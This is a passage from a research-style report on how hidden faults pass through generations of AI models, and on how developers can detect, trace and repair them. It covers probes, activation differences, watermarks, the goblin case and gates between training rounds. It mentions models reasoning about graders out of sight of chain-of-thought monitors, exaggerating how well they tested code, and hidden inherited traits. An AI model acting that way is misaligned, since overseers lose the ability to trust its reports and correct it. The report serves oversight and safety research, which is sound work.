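All the training used Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the generation-ten students never named the owl in 180 answers, but the probe score stayed positive on all 20 questions. The teachers still named the owl in at least 75% of their answers without the prompt, so the test could detect the preference. A developer who looked only at the students' answers without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

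Removing the prompt also reduced the students' probe scores to about 30% of their earlier size. The preference may therefore have been too weak to change the answers, rather than fully active but hidden.

A positive score also doesn't prove that a student prefers owls. A decoy direction, made from two sets of questions about dolphins, gave positive scores too. In a fourth lineage, which never passed on the habit of naming owls, the probe still gave students 15% to 18% of their teacher's score with the default prompt. The filter left only 444 examples in that lineage because the teacher answered mostly in words.

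The steering test helps separate these cases. The researchers took the average difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations at layer 26. At a strength close to the size of the activations themselves, the original model named the owl in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% without that prompt. When the researchers instead used students from the fourth lineage, or from a control lineage with no owl training, the original model never named the owl at that strength.

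So the student had learned something that could produce the behaviour even in the setting where the student itself did not show it. The test does not establish that the student relies on this direction when it does name the owl. The researchers also measured the direction with the default prompt, where the student's shift is larger.

The study covers one model, one harmless trait and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA at rank 16). Every generation started from the original weights, whereas a developer might continue training the previous model. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because an unusually large share of their teachers' data passed the filter. Across eight teachers trained in the same way, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight always named the owl. Cutting one student's training set to 444 examples reduced its owl answers from 36.7% to 3.9% on an earlier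 set of questions, so the amount of data matters a great deal. The percentages for generation ten therefore describe these three lineages and are not an estimate for a typical one.

Vo and colleagues cite some related evidence for other traits. In an experiment by Roe and colleagues, models trained repeatedly on ordinary text that showed one of seven traits. The trait usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where it grew, the writing got worse.

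### Comparing a successor with its predecessor

The owl probe needs teachers known to prefer owls. A developer looking for an unknown fault can instead compare the new model's activations with its predecessor's on ordinary text and try to interpret the difference.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took models before and after fine-tuning and ran both versions on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations between the two versions across the texts. They converted these averages into likely words and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists alone. Its averages produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with them turned a joke about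 a barista into one about cat coffee.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Results were similar whether the comparison used the chat model from just before the fine-tuning or the pretrained model from before any chat training. A comparison with an older reference model might therefore still work in a lineage, though Minder and colleagues did not test this.

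The method works much less well on broad training data. When the researchers mixed the false documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even their subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. A real round of training usually covers many subjects, so finding no trace would be weak evidence that a successor had inherited nothing.

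Comparing a student's activations before and after training can also mislead, because all fine-tuning shifts a model in partly the same way. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 copies of one model to have different traits and measured how each copy's activations shifted on neutral prompts. About half the size of each shift lay along a single shared direction. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly the same way, including pairs for traits that should be opposites. A developer should therefore train a control student on data from a teacher without the suspected trait, subtract the control's shift from the original student's, and examine what remains.

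Researchers have since tried to make the differences easier to read. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors, estimates how a difference in a middle layer would change the model's final layer, then converts that effect into words. STIFLE compares changes in weights instead of activations, but Egan and colleagues tested it on only one generation of students.

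### Predicting a trait before training

A developer who knows which traits to look for can use steering to get some warning of a problem in the data before paying for the training run. In tests by Blank and colleagues, steering mostly predicted which animal preferences would transfer. Peacocks were a partial exception. Steering easily produced a preference for them, but the student acquired it only after ten passes through the data, so testing the student after two passes would have missed it.

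They also trained students on text from teachers steered in random directions that had no obvious meaning. The students' activations still moved in the direction used to steer their teacher. A student can therefore inherit an internal change that questions about its preferences would not reveal, though a change in a random direction may have no harmful effect.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, start from the dataset and need no access to the teacher. They run the untrained student on the examples and average its activations at the end of each one. They then add this average to the student's activations while it answers test questions:

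new activation = old activation + α × dataset average

The researchers use the answers to predict how the student will behave after training. They tried this on datasets that seemed unrelated to the subjects hidden in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

| Hidden subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
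| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in any of the datasets, so the first two forecasts are useful. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low. The forecast for New York was wrong, apparently because training on the ordinary control data also nearly eliminated that preference. The method correctly predicted that each of four harmless-looking datasets would make the model less safe, but it did not identify the worst one.

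Wang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't know the outcome would find it harder to choose the value. The biased datasets also contained no ordinary examples. The method took less than a third of the computing time of a training run, so it could serve as an early warning. However, a low forecast is not a good reason to skip testing the trained model.

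### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. They trained it on about a million examples of tasks such as working out the original model's instructions or guessing the text just before or after a passage.

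The researchers then applied the oracle, without further training, to altered versions of the original model. Some of these hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It could also interpret the difference between two models' activations. In one case, it identified that a model had been trained on risky financial advice, although the prompt was unrelated to finance.

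A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question. It consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model under study (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

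*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used this tool during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A chain-of-thought monitor would miss this kind of influence. But a description can help with reconstruction and still contain false details, so the study added training on factual accuracy to reduce unsupported claims.

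These tools can work on a fine-tuned model without being retrained, though not consistently. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders built for four original models to 12 fine-tuned copies, each concealing the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The autoencoders' descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. The descriptions gave different words for copies that processed identical text, so the tool was not simply paraphrasing the prompt.

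A developer could therefore build the tool on a trusted reference model and use it on each successor, as long as the successors start from the reference model's weights. It is less certain that a developer could describe the difference between two generations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such a description can be trusted only if parts of an activation correspond consistently to parts of the text, a condition nobody had previously tested.

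No published study appears to have used either tool on a student that inherited a hidden trait from filtered data, or on a later generation in a line of models. The tests with secret words are only a rough substitute, because researchers deliberately trained the models in them to hint at the word.

### Whether a probe works on the next model

A probe built for one model may fail on its successor if training changes how the model represents a concept. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each of four pretrained models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to the version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output.

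He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the main test, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the original models, and their scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 after distillation. On a second set of requests, the change was between −0.015 and +0.042.

The probes kept working even though distillation rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 30 to 35 degrees. A probe measures movement along one direction and ignores any at right angles to it. In a simple model of the data, a 30-degree rotation should leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. The probes kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that did not affect them. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

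A probe can raise more false alarms even when its AUC is stable, because AUC does not depend on the threshold the developer chooses. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the original models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The developer should therefore reset the threshold for each generation using fresh examples, even if the probe still ranks requests correctly.

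Tsatsos's students started from the same weights as the models he had built the probes on, and in that case directions can last through long training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, taken from early in a model's pretraining, could still steer the finished chat model. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features, are less reliable. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders built for pretrained models worked well on the chat version of Mistral-7B but poorly on that of a small Gemma model.

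If the successor is trained from new random weights, the old directions have no particular meaning in it. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tried to translate probes between unrelated models. They ran both models on the same 600 ordinary sentences and calculated the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other. On three tests about the content of a prompt, such as whether it was unsafe, the translated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance accuracy of probes built directly on the new model.

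The result was worse for probes that predicted the model's own behaviour, specifically when it would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and that of a simpler type fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This was partly because the old and new models gave in to users on different questions, so the old labels were wrong for the new model. This result is more relevant to a lineage because inherited faults are also behavioural. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model if the labelled examples are still available.

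In these studies, researchers followed only the owl probe over several generations of model-generated data. Nobody appears to have done this with a probe that detects deception or sabotage, or in a lineage where each generation is a new network.

### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

A student that behaves exactly like its teacher may still produce that behaviour in a different way. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller student trained to match GPT-2's output probabilities. They looked for the circuit, or set of components, that each model needs to continue a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4 when the numbers appear among unrelated words.

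Both models could do this, but the student had merged the work of two of the teacher's components into one and dropped another. It also depended more on the components it kept. When the researchers disabled the part that detects numbers, the teacher's preference for the right answer fell by 33% and the student's by 88%. When they disabled the part that works out the next number, the drops were 35% and 78%. Students were also more fragile than their teachers in a BERT pair and in a Llama pair with 8 and 4 billion parameters.

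Similar performance did not guarantee similar circuits. The BERT student came closer to its teacher's performance on this task than DistilGPT2 did, but its components matched its teacher's less closely. A developer who has worked out how a teacher refuses harmful requests therefore can't assume that the student refuses in the same way, or that its refusal is as hard to disable. This point about refusal is an inference, because Haskins and Adams tested models on simple language tasks. No published study appears to have compared the circuits for refusal or honesty in a teacher and its student.

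With animal preferences, something closer to the teacher's mechanism does seem to transfer, since Blank and colleagues found much the same direction in teacher and student. Their students were the same size as the teacher and started from the same weights, whereas DistilGPT2 had half as many layers as GPT-2. Developers might also be able to train for a matching mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) rewards a student for imitating selected components of its teacher as well as the teacher's outputs, and reports better performance than training on outputs alone. The developer has to know which of the teacher's components matter, and if one is faulty, the student will learn to copy the fault more exactly.

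## Finding and repairing a fault when successors are already in training

Sometimes a developer discovers a fault only after the faulty model has written training data for its successor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case, in which the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The next model was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause.

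### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began to check it for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

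The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use language playfully. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

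The prompt alone could not explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the training for the personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it favoured the answers that mentioned these creatures.

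OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often in its rollouts. Some rollouts then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

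This evidence is consistent with the loop, but it does not show how much of the habit came from reusing the rollouts. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with those examples and one without, and OpenAI reports no such test.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress mentions of creatures.

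### What a less visible fault would lack

A program can search for the word "goblin". Suppose the word appears in one of every 10,000 responses and then becomes 175% more common. A search of a million responses from each model would find about 100 cases before the change and 275 after it.

Now suppose the habit is exaggerating how thoroughly the model has tested its code. Finding cases requires comparing each claim with what the model did, and a person who checks 1,000 responses from each model will probably find none. A model judge could check all two million. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of the honest responses, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each model, and chance variation in that number could easily hide the 175 extra cases.

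Users would also be less likely to complain, since an exaggerated test report looks like good work. If the habit were equally common everywhere, no group of users would stand out as the Nerdy ones did. OpenAI's comparison of rewards also required sorting the answers into those with creatures and those without, and a developer cannot do the same for a fault they cannot recognise in a single answer.

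### Why shorter cycles make correction harder

Suppose finding the cause of a fault takes 20 weeks, counted from the day the faulty model begins writing training data. A developer that starts a new successor every 20 weeks will have started one by then, while a developer that starts one every five weeks will have started four.

A shorter cycle also leaves less time to notice the fault before the next model starts training. If users report a rare fault once every ten weeks on average, and the reports come at random, the chance of at least one report is 86% within 20 weeks but only 39% within five.

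With four successors, the cause may no longer be in one place. The original reward may have shaped the first model, whose answers went into the second model's fine-tuning data, and so on. Removing the reward would then leave the habit in three later datasets. Seeing the habit persist, the developer might even conclude that the reward had never caused it.

AI can also speed up the diagnosis, as Codex did for OpenAI, but some of the delay may come from waiting for evidence. Suppose 12 of the 20 weeks are spent waiting for enough complaints and eight on analysis. If AI makes the analysis four times as fast, the diagnosis takes 14 weeks, and two successors will have started on a five-week cycle. That is fewer than the four that would have started with the slower analysis, but still more than the one affected when both the analysis and the cycle were slow.

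Anthropic describes a similar limit in its own work, citing Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall speed. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

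The reviewer and the code it reviews may also come from the same lineage. For example, a grader trained on the goblin data might score answers with goblins higher and select more of them for the next round. A developer can keep a model from before the fault as an independent check. That model may be too weak to judge its successors' hardest work, though, and this problem gets worse with every generation.

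### Whether small faults compound

In a May 2026 issue of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark gives a simple calculation of how errors could build up. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy after t generations is 0.999ᵗ, which is 95.1% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

Anthropic raises the same worry in its warning about compounding misalignment, but gives no numbers. It fears that faults could keep "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. It also describes a better possibility, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find new solutions, or wise enough to halt development.

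Clark's calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs a fault. To see how much repair would help, imagine that a model has 1,000 separate behaviours, each either sound or faulty. In each round, a sound behaviour becomes faulty with probability e, and the developer repairs a faulty one with probability r. If f is the faulty share,

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ(1 − r) + (1 − fₜ)e

The share stops changing when new faults and repairs balance, which happens at

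f = e / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, the model settles at about 20 faulty behaviours. Each round then adds about one new fault and repairs about one old one. The table starts from a model with no faults and uses the same fault rate throughout.

| Faults repaired per round | Faulty after 50 rounds | Faulty after 500 rounds | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 39.4% | 100% |
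| 1% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

So even modest repair prevents the steady decline in Clark's example, but it makes less difference early on. After 50 rounds, the faulty share is 3.9% if 1% of faults are repaired each round, compared with 4.9% without repair.

Shorter cycles also matter because the repair rate is measured per round. Suppose a team repairs 5% of known faults in each 20-week round. If rounds shorten to five weeks and the team works no faster, it repairs about 1.3% per round. If each round still adds as many faults as before, the long-run share rises from 2% to about 7%. If the shorter rounds change the model less and add proportionally fewer faults, the share stays about the same.

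The model leaves out faults that nobody can detect. If a tenth of new faults are undetectable, they accumulate as in Clark's calculation, but ten times more slowly. After 500 rounds, nearly 5% of behaviours would have an undetectable fault. With the better repair rate, the share with a detectable fault would have settled at about 2%.

It also assumes that faults do not interfere with repair, which may be wrong if the lineage supplies its own checkers. Suppose the repair rate falls steadily as faults spread and reaches zero when 10% of behaviours are faulty. If the developer starts by repairing 5% of faults per round, the faulty share still settles, at about 2.7%. If the developer starts at 1%, faults accumulate and weaken repair further until every behaviour is faulty. Even the 5% starting rate fails if something pushes the faulty share above about 7.5%. These numbers are only illustrative,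 but they show why an independent checker could matter more than a faster one.

Real faults also differ in severity, and one sabotaged safety test matters more than 20 verbal habits. Faults can also change before anyone repairs them. A preference for owls weakened over ten generations without repair, while self-distillation removed most refusals in one short run. Nobody has measured e or r for a real lineage, so the calculation cannot predict how many faults a future model will have.

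### How fast the cycle may tighten

How much this matters depends on whether rounds keep getting faster. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that AI will help build better AI without setting off a runaway acceleration. He writes that such an acceleration would require a closed loop, larger gains from each model than from the last, and a process that stays efficient. He expects friction to prevent this and progress to look more linear than exponential.

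Lambert argues that AI can automate research that lowers a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, but that a good model has to do well on many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in training after pretraining lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, particularly in gaining it without damaging other skills. He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, since they increasingly repeat one another's work. Finally, he argues that people will still decide which projects get expensive computing resources.

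The research group Epoch AI treats the second point more formally in *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In the usual economic model, whether AI research speeds itself up without limit depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to extra research. Epoch AI adds a third quantity, how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. For example, a thousand agents can plan many experiments at once, but they still have to wait if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

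The best public evidence on the pace of progress is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which compares the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

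METR gives two possible reasons why its estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data includes Anthropic's unreleased models. From the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders may therefore notice a change of pace later than Anthropic's staff do.

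METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no bottleneck in computing power or data (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But METR said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

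The measured gains come mainly from well-specified tasks that a program or model can grade. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that such gains do not show that models have the other abilities needed to keep improving themselves. He cites a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. Diagnosing a fault requires the same ability, because an investigator has to abandon explanations that don't fit. If this weakness lasts, AI may shorten the training cycle more than the time needed to diagnose faults.

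METR's findings count against some versions of the argument from friction. Tom Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace of progress from extra AI labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would already have prevented such a speed-up. He adds that a shortage could still slow progress later, and that some of the recent gain may have come from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning.

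Lambert predicted in March that 2026 would bring a big step forward, so the findings do not refute him. He and those who expect a runaway acceleration disagree about what happens next, and one year of faster progress fits both views. In *Where I stand on RSI*, from September, he wrote that fundamental breakthroughs requiring imagination would make him reconsider.

Training rounds could become much faster even if Lambert is right that rapid progress will not lead to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he finds it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least for choosing the design and training data of the current kind of model. Inherited faults enter when the data is chosen. With this automation, a developer could run many more rounds per year, and the problem of overlapping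 successors would get worse even if each round brought a smaller improvement.

None of these figures gives the time between successors. Progress can double because new models arrive twice as often or because each one improves twice as much. More frequent models would mean that more are in training while a fault is being diagnosed, whereas larger improvements would make each new model harder to check with older ones.

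An outside check can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review about 16 weeks after July 15. If a new model started training every five weeks, three successors could have started in that time.

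### Choosing a repair

The quickest repair is an instruction that suppresses the symptom, such as the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex. It takes effect as soon as the developer changes the prompt, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

The instruction works only in prompts that include it. If the model writes training data under a different prompt, it can pass on the habit to its successors while the public product looks normal. The developer should therefore keep measuring the habit without the instruction. The developer could also have the model write answers with the instruction in its prompt, then train it on those answers with the instruction removed. This self-distillation could build the correction into the weights, although it would need testing for side effects,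 like any other round of training.

Unlearning also changes the weights, and it takes much less compute than training a new model. However, a successor's further training could easily undo it unless the developer also distils the corrected model into a new network, which takes much more compute than unlearning alone. Most of the evidence on unlearning is about removing knowledge or skills, so it is less certain how well it would work on a habit or a motive.

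If several successors are already in training, the developer would have to apply unlearning to each one and test it separately. The same procedure may work on one successor and fail on another because they have learned from different data.

A developer can also go back to a model from before the fault, if it has saved the weights and has a reliable test for the fault. Finding the right model can be quick. If there are 16 saved models in order and the last is known to be faulty, testing the eighth shows which half contains the first faulty model, and three more tests find it. This method assumes that the fault persists once it appears. A habit that grows gradually has no clear starting point, so the developer must choose how much of it to tolerate.

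Going back to an earlier model does not help if the developer then repeats the same training. If OpenAI had returned to a model from before GPT-5.1 and kept the Nerdy reward, the new models would probably have started mentioning goblins again. The developer also has to remove any data that the faulty models wrote, selected or graded. Records of where each example came from make this far easier.

Returning to an earlier model discards the progress made since. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, going back six months would discard about as much progress as the company used to make in a year. Faster progress therefore increases the loss, while shorter cycles make this repair more likely to be needed. A developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to settle for an instruction instead.

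Filtering the data and retraining is the slowest repair, but it can remove the cause. The developer may be able to keep the pretrained model if the fault is in the fine-tuning examples, but may have to start again from random weights if it is in the pretraining data. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained on its filtered data, so its account does not show how well the repair worked.

A filter can only remove faults it detects, and even then it may not remove enough. A rule that deleted every mention of a creature would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs, while a rule that matched only goblins would have missed trolls. A student can also pick up the fault from filtered data through subliminal learning, so if the teacher and student share starting weights, it is safer to repair the teacher and regenerate the data with it.

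If a fault has affected four successors, the developer may not need to retrain all of them. A repaired version of the first could write new data for the latest, and the developer could abandon the two in between. But the abandoned models may have solved problems that the first could not, and those solutions would be lost. The developer could keep the solutions that a proof checker can verify and use them to train a network with different starting weights, which should reduce the risk of passing on the fault.

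The developer can also repair different models in different ways. It can give the released model an instruction to protect users while it corrects the data for a successor that is early in training. If a successor is nearly finished, the developer may want to try unlearning before discarding the whole run.

Whichever repair the developer chooses, they should test for more than the original symptom, because a model that has stopped saying "goblin" might mention trolls and pigeons instead. They should look for related habits, test the model with and without the prompts that first produced the fault, and test it again after any further training.

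## Deciding whether to run the next round

A developer can remove a faulty model's influence only if it knows which examples that model wrote, selected or graded. The developer can seldom tell this from the text alone, so it has to keep records from the first round on. It needs the same records to judge whether another round is safe to start.

### What to have on record

In the maths lineage, the first entry would cover the batch of 2,400 accepted solutions. It would identify the exact checkpoint that generated them, preferably by a hash (a short code computed from the weights file that changes if the file changes). It would also give the full prompt, the temperature and seeds, the version of the answer key and checking program, and the number of rejected solutions. The entry for generation one would list this batch among its training data, along with the checkpoint that training started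 from.

These links let a program trace ancestry in both directions. If the second-generation model flatters users, the developer can list every batch it wrote and every later model that trained on one. The record should also include graders and filters, because a grader's scores can pass on a hidden trait even when the grader writes none of the text.

The original human data, the held-out examples of rare cases, and the weights of the reference model should stay out of the pipeline. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend placing checks before any irreversible action. Deleting a lineage's last copy of the human data or the reference weights is such an action.

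Public records of this kind are often poor. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and more than half of those given were wrong. A licence is much simpler to record than a chain of teachers. A company can keep better records of its own models, but it depends on others for records of the ancestry of an outside teacher or a downloaded dataset.

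Even a perfect record can't show that a model is sound. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. They compare this to a bibliography, where a reference to an invented paper can look just like a real one until someone searches the literature. Similarly, two teachers could produce the same entry, "correct solutions, all checks passed", when only one has a hidden fault, and the developer has to test the models to find out which.

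### Watermarks as tracers

When there is no record of where a text came from, a watermark can sometimes show its source. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each position, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The probability of it containing 130 or more by chance is below one in 50,000.

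A student trained on such text can acquire the same slight preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected this preference in a student with open weights when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. Even a very small preference can be detected, because the developer can have the student write as much as it likes. In 100,000 tokens, a green share of 51% is more than six standard deviations above chance.

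However, the signal can disappear. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu and colleagues found that student models lost a learned watermark after further fine-tuning on ordinary text. Most successors would receive such fine-tuning. Paraphrasing by another model also weakens a watermark. In code and calculations, the watermark is weak from the start because the model has few choices of wording.

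A watermark also can't show that a model graded the data or chose among human-written texts, since that model wrote none of the words. Another drawback is that watermarking deliberately favours certain tokens, and the student learns this distortion. Watermarks are therefore most useful for finding text that entered a dataset by accident, while a developer that controls its own pipeline learns more from a written record.

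### Gates between rounds

A gate is a condition that a developer must meet before the next round starts. The table compares five proposed gates, with rough estimates of the delay each would cause.

| Gate | Failure it could catch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | A warning that a test recorded but nobody acted on | Hours or days, if the evidence is ready |
| Tests by outsiders | A mistake that the developer's staff and models share | Weeks or months |
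| Separate models for writing and grading | A fault that a model approves in its own work | Little, but the independent grader may be weaker |
| Minimum interval | A rare fault that appears only in use | Up to the whole interval |
| Halt when a measure drifts | A gradual change that looks small in each round | The time needed to investigate alarms |

Sign-off is quick, but it adds little protection if a manager approves every round after reading an AI-written summary. Li and colleagues write that whoever signs needs the evidence, the time and the power to act. Time is becoming scarcer. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that days of agent work per researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

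In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. He would have them assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Working inside the company would save them some of the time outsiders need to learn how it operates, and could let them inspect the generated data. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and it has since begun working with them. Their independence matters as much as their access. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment of its progress and that METR has close ties to the industry.

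A proposal published by 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese commentary, would separate the steps of the loop so that no single system could complete it alone. It sorts AI research into five levels, and the rules get stricter at each:

| Level | What the AI does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
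| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limited permissions and mandatory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development |

The maths lineage would probably be at level 2, since people set the goal and the selection rule. But a ranking by autonomy can miss harmful runs. People also set the procedure for the self-distillation runs that removed most of Phi-4's refusals, and isolation and logs would not have prevented that damage.

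Halting whenever a measure drifts causes little disruption if alarms are rare, but false alarms increase with the number of measures. If a developer tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per round, about 18% of rounds with nothing wrong will trigger at least one. Raising every threshold would reduce the interruptions but miss more real changes. It is usually better to start by repeating the test that raised the alarm, using new questions.

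### How often to run the expensive checks

A developer could run cheap tests after every round and call in outsiders less often. Li and colleagues give a formula for the longest acceptable gap. If each step is sound with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all sound with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this above a target τ, the gap can be at most

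L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

Suppose a round has a 95% chance of adding no serious fault (p = 0.95), and the developer wants at least an 80% chance that every round since the last full check was sound. Under the formula, the developer can run four rounds between checks, or 22 if p is 0.99. No published study has measured p for a lineage, so the developer would have to guess it and should guess low.

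Their example shows why the formula is not enough. In a task of 100 steps with p = 0.95, they assume that each check repairs an unsound state 99% of the time. With a check every 13 steps, the chance that at least one repair fails is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, it is at most 1.0%, because only one check can fail. This comparison favors the late check, but it rests on the assumption that 100 steps of accumulated error are as easy to repair as 13. In a lineage, a late repair may mean discarding several models, so earlier checks are worth more than this calculation suggests.

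### What a waiting period would buy

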